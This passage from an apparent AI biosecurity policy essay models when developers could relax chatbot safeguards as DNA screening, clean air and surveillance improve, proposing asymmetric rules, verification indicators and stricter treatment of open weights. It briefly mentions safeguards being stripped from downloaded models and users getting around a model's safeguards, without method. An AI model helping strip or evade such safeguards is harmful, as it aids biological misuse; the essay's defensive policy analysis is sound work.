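| No defenses, both safeguards | 600 | 350 | 950 |
| Defenses, both safeguards | 180 | 350 | 530 |
| Defenses, narrow classifier only | 360 | 50 | 410 |

Relaxing the safeguard reduces protection against attack somewhat, but fewer people die overall than under either alternative. The objection is therefore strong against fixed limits that developers are allowed to reach, and weaker against rules that require them to keep every safeguard whose benefits outweigh its harms.

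Koessler and colleagues worry that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors as background risk, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Better defenses could cause a similar problem if several developers each used the same improvement to justify more risk from their own models.

### When funding lapses

Defenses can weaken. CDC's surveillance budget, for example, is shrinking. Kapoor and Narayanan, who would rather build resilience than restrict AI models, call the US government's record on resilience "underwhelming". Resilience needs laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan think decades of accumulated procedure have made the government bad at all of this. A developer that relaxed its safeguards because of a public program would be relying on that government to keep funding the program.

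If the defenses weaken, a developer can restore the classifier on a model it hosts, though users keep whatever they learned while the safeguards were weaker. Restoring safeguards doesn't work once the developer has published the weights, because small teams can cheaply strip safeguards from a model they can download, as Bernardi and colleagues note. The possibility that defenses will weaken is therefore a much stronger objection to publishing weights than to loosening a classifier.

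Some defenses also lapse faster than others. Sequencing stops soon after its funding ends, whereas a filter or lamp may keep working for a while without maintenance.

Safeguards on models can lapse too. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that classifiers made up close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, that nothing required companies to keep them, and that competitors might drop them to save money. Kapoor and Narayanan write that a technical breakthrough could make dangerous models cheap to train, leaving a society that had relied on restricting models with little else to protect it. Neither model safeguards nor physical defenses are dependable enough to justify neglecting the other.

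### Disagreements about how much defense can do

Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that early detection, air purification such as far-UVC, protective equipment and rapid vaccines are worth pursuing, but he expects little from them in the near term. Pathogens spread by themselves, whereas people have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of others very quickly. Technology might one day shift the balance, he writes, but "until then, preventative safeguards will be our main line of defense".

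The words "until then" make this a conditional position. Amodei would presumably accept another main line of defense if the balance shifted, though the essay doesn't say how anyone would know that it had. The reasoning also applies better to vaccines and surveillance, which depend on a fast response, than to a filter that is already running. The stronger reason to expect little from clean air in 2026 is that few rooms have enough of it.

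Amodei's later essays also focus mainly on AI developers. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the US government be able to block a model if outside testing shows that it poses unacceptable biological risks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that whether people can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. The first premise of the argument above implies that this also depends on what happens after the model answers.

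Esvelt (2026) is even more doubtful about medicine. In *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid*, he argues that much of the medical and political establishment is wrong to trust better vaccines and treatments to stop engineered pandemics. He writes that defenses that usually work against natural evolution will fail against a competent attacker who can see them and plan around them. Faster vaccines would address Amodei's worry about speed but not this one. In an earlier interview, which the blogger Patrick Huie quotes, Esvelt advised designers to assume that the adversary is smarter than they are and has already examined their defenses. Esvelt concluded that physical barriers between people and pathogens are more dependable than biological countermeasures.

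Under Esvelt's reasoning, a conditional threshold would give little credit for vaccines and more for clean air and protective equipment. *The Four Pillars*, however, includes rapid medical countermeasures among the defenses that should work against even the most sophisticated engineered pathogens.

Scharfman and Strahle think AI helps attackers faster than it helps defenders, because AI assistance could improve at the speed of computing while physical infrastructure can't. If so, defenses could spread every year and still remove too little of a growing risk. A developer would then have to compare how fast defenses and capabilities are growing before relaxing any safeguards. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, concludes that layered defenses should be in place before the capabilities mature.

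Kaelber doubts that stronger safeguards on leading models would prevent biological threats as well as they would prevent cyberattacks, because chatbots aren't the key AI tools for designing biological molecules. He considers the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses the foundation of defense. If Kaelber is right, strict safeguards on chatbots prevent less harm than their developers assume, and the case for relaxing the most burdensome ones is stronger at any level of defense. But his argument is about designing molecules, and much of the concern about novices is that a chatbot could guide them through work on known pathogens, a risk that chatbot safeguards address directly.

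### Whether weak defenses justify stricter safeguards

If strong defenses can justify relaxing safeguards, weak defenses should be able to justify tightening them. Anthropic already applies part of this reasoning in its February Risk Report, which cites the difficulty of building robust defenses as a reason to prioritize biological risks. Anthropic's policy has no matching provision for relaxing safeguards if defenses improve.

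Adding a safeguard should take less evidence than removing one because wrongly relaxing safeguards would cause more deaths than wrongly tightening them. In the notional case, a developer should drop the broad block only if it is at least 71% confident that defenses are strong, and should add the block if there is more than a 29% chance that defenses are absent. These percentages would change if the harms from each error were different, and a sufficiently burdensome safeguard would not be worth adding whether defenses were strong or absent.

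Tightening safeguards because defenses are weak can also count the same weakness twice. A capability threshold may not mention defenses, but the people who set it made assumptions about them. If they assumed that screening was patchy and few buildings had clean air, the threshold is already as strict as those conditions require. Weak defenses justify going further only if those people assumed better ones, or if defenses have deteriorated since. Suppose screening stopped 20% of attempts when a developer set its threshold and now stops only 10%. The share of attempts that get through has risen from 80% to 90%, so a given model adds an eighth more harm. That might justify safeguards for a model just below the threshold, but not for one far below it.

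Anthropic and OpenAI both specify the AI tools in their baselines but not the defenses, so outsiders can't tell whether either company's threshold already accounts for weak defenses. Until developers state what they assumed, the safest conclusion is that today's defenses are too weak to justify relaxing safeguards. Arguing for stricter safeguards also requires evidence that the thresholds were set too leniently.

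Stricter safeguards may also achieve less than the formula suggests. A broad block on virology would hinder some of the people developing better screening, tests and treatments, so a rule that restricted everyone when defenses were weak could keep those defenses weak for longer.

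## Writing a safeguard rule that responds to deployment

Someone drafting a policy has to decide which safeguards can change as defenses spread, what evidence would justify a change, and who checks that evidence. The main options differ in how much they rely on measurements of outside defenses, and many of those measurements don't exist yet.

### Four designs

| Design | What can change | Main advantage | Main drawback |
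| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything fixed | Nothing | Nobody has to measure defenses | Burdensome safeguards stay after they stop being worthwhile |
| Fixed threshold, variable safeguards | What a model above the threshold must have | Essential safeguards stay in place | Needs reliable data on deployment |
| Moving threshold | The level of ability that triggers safeguards | Spares weaker models the whole burden | Leaves those models with no safeguards if defenses lapse |
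| Fixed safeguards, wider vetted access | Who can use restricted features | Helps researchers whatever the state of defenses | Depends on good vetting |

Fixed rules are quick to apply. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how, in August 2026, the company concluded it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day, along with stricter security controls and a pause on internal work that did not yet meet them. OpenAI only had to judge the model, whereas a rule that also depended on how many of the world's computers had up-to-date software would have required far more data.

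With a fixed threshold and variable safeguards, the developer runs the same capability tests but can drop a burdensome measure, such as the hypothetical broad block on virology, when defenses are strong. The developer keeps the narrow classifier and continues to protect the weights.

A moving threshold follows most directly from the argument about expected harm, but it is the riskiest design if defenses lapse. Suppose a policy requires safeguards for any model that would add at least 3,000 expected deaths a year. In the notional case, that covers any model that raises the chance of success by at least 0.3 percentage points. If defenses then remove 70% of the harm, the threshold could rise to 1 percentage point. A model just below the new threshold would need no safeguards, but it would add almost 10,000 expected deaths a year if the defenses lapsed.

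Wider vetted access, which OpenAI already offers to some defenders, requires no estimate of outside defenses. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tests models on 542 expert-written questions that fit this approach. Models should refuse 249 of the questions for everyone, answer 149 about dual-use research only for verified researchers, and always answer the other 144, which are harmless. Nearly all of the 52 models SecureBio tested answered nearly all of the harmless questions, and the most restrictive answered 75%. Safeguards therefore seem to interfere little with ordinary biology. They presumably hinder science mostly by restricting dual-use research, where vetting can help.

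Vetting can also fail, as it could have with Anthropic's contractors, and it tends to favor researchers at well-known institutions over students and people in poorer countries. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) suggests that developers consider giving trusted users access for defensive work before opening powerful biological tools to others. It also calls DNA synthesis screening an important societal safeguard, but doesn't propose relaxing other safeguards because of it.

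### The Mythos Preview precedent

Anthropic has already tried giving defenders access first in cybersecurity. On April 7, 2026, it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that the company did not plan to make this version generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes how it gave the model to partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that in October Anthropic merged this program with another into three tiers of access.

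Defenders got a head start but have fixed few of the flaws so far. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or 12%. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck found only 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, about 4% of those disclosed. Anthropic says the bottleneck is people's capacity to sort and report flaws and to design and deploy patches. Invalid reports waste some of that capacity. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool, examined 34 reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

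Seven months after defenders got access, about nine in ten disclosed flaws had no known patch. A rule that relaxed safeguards at that point would have treated the head start as protection. A rule for biology should be based on working defenses, not on the time or money defenders have received.

The precedent also shows why a developer and its government should agree on a procedure in advance. SecureBio calls the early access an "ad hoc success" because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. When Anthropic released Fable two months later, officials worried that users could get around its safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. The department has since lifted its restrictions, and the public can use Fable again. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must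 Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standing forum in which developers and outside security experts would jointly decide which capabilities need limits. Such a forum could also decide when defenses are good enough to relax a safeguard.

### Why buildings change more slowly than software

Early access helps software defenders directly because the model that finds a flaw can also help write the patch, which a software company can then send to millions of computers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reports that researchers usually keep a new flaw private for about 90 days to give the software's maintainers time to fix it. Even short delays can matter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which an AI model that anyone can download turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

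Installing filters takes physical work that an AI model can't do. Someone has to choose, pay for, fit and maintain the equipment in each building, and factories have to make every unit. That is why the notional far-UVC program would take 20 years. But unlike a software patch, which usually fixes one flaw, a filter removes particles regardless of which pathogen they carry, so a building program doesn't have to start again each time a new AI model appears.

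Synthesis screening changes at both speeds, because developers can update screening software within months, but getting more suppliers to use it may take new laws. A safeguard rule therefore needs different timetables for different defenses. It can credit air cleaning only where equipment is already running, since few buildings could be fitted with it during a head start of a few months.

### Indicators for each defense

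A rule needs indicators that someone outside the AI company can check. The table lists proposed indicators, which where possible use quantities that public sources already report. The age limits are judgments based on how quickly each defense can change.

| Defense | Indicator | Latest public figure | Who could verify it | Maximum age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screening: detection | Share of sequences of concern that suppliers flag | Median of 96.75% among volunteers (July 2026) | NIST | 3 months |
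| Screening: coverage and follow-up | Share of unannounced test orders that suppliers handle correctly, including orders with no link to federal funding | None; in one small test, suppliers followed up on 9 of 12 orders | NIST or a foreign counterpart | 6 months |
| Metagenomic surveillance | Share of people covered, and days from sample to usable result | 4% of Americans; 14 days | CDC or an independent laboratory | 3 months |
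| Ventilation and filtration | Share of occupied rooms where measured clean air meets a chosen standard | 31% of 304 Nebraska classrooms were close to or above the ordinary design rate for outdoor air | Building inspectors | 1 year |
| Far-UVC | Share of people's indoor time spent in rooms with working lamps | None | Inspectors with light meters | 1 year |

If a figure is missing or past its age limit, the developer should assume no improvement since the baseline. In December 2026, the developer would give no new credit for far-UVC, because the Nebraska classrooms can't represent a whole country. It would also give none for any part of screening, because the detection figure dates from July and nobody publishes a figure for coverage. Surveillance would count only after new measurements and timed exercises to test the official response.

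Verifiers need to be independent of the companies that benefit from relaxed safeguards. SecureBio supplies some of the best data on wastewater sequencing, but the OpenAI Foundation is paying it to speed up its results. Someone else should confirm those results before OpenAI relaxes a safeguard because of them. NIST and CDC don't have this conflict, though both depend on annual budgets.

New laws could provide better data. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) recommends that Congress set requirements for how much of the country biological monitoring covers and how quickly it detects threats. It also proposes a dedicated multi-year fund for monitoring. The requirements would give a safeguard rule official figures to use, and the fund would make a sudden lapse in monitoring less likely.

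Measurements of model safeguards should be dated too. SecureBio found that over three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous questions rose by almost 30%, while those of GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 fell. A developer that relaxes one safeguard because the others are strong should test the others at least every three months.

### Relaxing slowly and tightening quickly

In the notional case, the developer should drop the broad block only if it is at least 71% confident that defenses are strong. Suppose it is 90% confident and drops the block, and Congress then cuts the surveillance budget. The cut might lower the developer's confidence to 65% without proving that defenses have failed. The developer should then restore the block at once and investigate afterward, because each month without the block causes a net loss of 25 lives if defenses have failed, while each month with it causes a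 net loss of 10 if they are still strong.

An asymmetric rule could work like this:

1. The developer always keeps the narrow classifier and the protection of the weights.
2. It relaxes one burdensome safeguard at a time, and only after independent verifiers have reported two readings in a row above a set level. It uses the cautious end of each estimate.
3. It opens the restricted feature to vetted users first, then to everyone if no problems appear.
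4. It restores the safeguard within days if a reading falls below a second, lower level or passes its age limit, or if a law or budget that supports the defense lapses.
5. It repeats the whole calculation before releasing a more capable model.

Setting the threshold for restoring a safeguard below the threshold for relaxing it prevents constant switching. If the developer relaxes a safeguard when screening coverage reaches 80% and restores it when coverage falls below 70%, a dip to 79% doesn't trigger a change. Vetted researchers should keep their access when the developer tightens the rules for everyone else. Otherwise, a lapse in defenses could interrupt the work of people trying to repair them.

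The main drawback of this asymmetry is that some safeguards will stay in place too long. While verification is under way, the broad block needlessly delays medical research. Vetted access can reduce these delays before verification is finished.

### One notional model at two levels of deployment

Without outside defenses, the notional model adds 3,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose that at a low level of deployment, screening stops 10% of attempts that would otherwise succeed, and the other defenses prevent 5% of the remaining deaths. The model then adds 2,565 expected deaths a year. At a high level of deployment, the figures are 50% and 40%, and the model adds 900.

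As before, the narrow classifier prevents 60% of the added deaths but causes 50 deaths a year by delaying research. The broad block prevents half of the remaining deaths, and the research delays it creates cause 300 deaths a year. The table shows total deaths from misuse and delayed research.

| Safeguards | Low deployment | High deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow classifier only | 1,076 | 410 |
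| Narrow classifier and broad block | 863 | 530 |
| Both, with vetted access for researchers who do 60% of the affected work | 683 | 350 |

Without vetted access, the developer should keep the broad block while deployment of outside defenses is low and drop it when deployment is high. The block causes 300 deaths a year and would prevent 600 if there were no outside defenses, so it prevents more deaths than it causes until those defenses remove half of the harm.

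Suppose defenses reach the high level, the developer drops the block, and screening then falls back to its low level. The block would prevent 324 deaths, enough to outweigh the harm it does, so the developer should restore it. If surveillance and clean air fell back instead, the block would prevent 285 deaths, slightly too few to outweigh that harm. The inputs are too uncertain to rely on so small a margin, so a cautious developer would restore the block here too.

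Vetted access gives the lowest total at both levels. The table assumes that no attacker passes the vetting. If a tenth of the attackers whom the broad block would stop did pass, the totals would rise to about 734 and 368, still the lowest in each column. At high deployment, blocking everyone except vetted researchers gives a lower total than dropping the block if those researchers do more than 40% of the affected work and no attacker passes the vetting. Developers should therefore try wider vetted access before they rely on outside defenses. A conditional threshold is most useful when much of the research happens where vetting can't reach.

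### Why open-weight models need separate treatment

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the developer can no longer restore safeguards that users have removed. It also permanently loses the option to control access or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from Britain's AI Security Institute.

Suppose strong defenses last five years and then disappear for the next five. A developer that hosts the notional model could use only the narrow classifier for the first five years, then restore the broad block. The model would add 360 deaths a year at first and 600 a year afterward, or 4,800 in total. If the developer had published the weights and attackers had removed every safeguard, the model would add 900 deaths a year and then 3,000, or 19,500 in total. This assumes no equally capable model was already public; if one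 was, publishing another would add far fewer deaths.

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should therefore assume the weakest defenses that are plausible over the years people will use the model. It should rely little on a temporary program or a budget that Congress renews each year. This makes publication harder to justify, which is a loss for researchers, because open models let them keep their data private and study how models work. But a developer can't take weights back once it has published them, and it can still publish later if defenses prove durable.

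Open models also limit how long safeguards on closed ones remain useful. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model on a broad index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Most other measures put open models four to seven months behind closed ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in overall ability between January and May 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a US government evaluation, found that this Chinese open model, released in June, was about as capable overall as a closed model released six months earlier. On cyber tasks, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*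 gives a similar figure for October. The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

There is less evidence on biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other capabilities. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biological tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks. SecureBio found that even the most cautious open model it tested refused fewer than half of the dangerous questions.

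A lag of three to seven months is long enough to update screening software but far too short to equip a country's buildings, so work on defenses that take years to build has to start before a dangerous capability appears. A rule for closed models should also require a review whenever an open model matches them in biology, because strict safeguards may then burden researchers without stopping many attackers.

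### Signs that the rule is failing

A regulator or outside reviewer could watch for these warning signs:

- **Credit for promises.** A developer relaxes a safeguard after a government announces a program, before anyone has verified that it works.
- **Good scores on scheduled tests only.** Suppliers do well in NIST's monthly tests but mishandle unannounced orders.
- **Slow tightening.** A reading expires or a program loses its funding, and weeks later the safeguard is still relaxed. A yearly drill, in which the developer has to restore a safeguard by a deadline, would reveal this before a real lapse.
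- **Unexplained drift.** A model starts refusing fewer dangerous questions although no indicator of outside defenses has improved.
- **Double counting.** Several developers claim credit for the same improvement in screening, and nobody adds up the total risk.
- **Weak vetting.** Investigators find attempted misuse by vetted users, or a developer can't say who has access.
- **Shut-out defenders.** People who build screening tools or analyze wastewater wait months for access, while users of open models face no restrictions.
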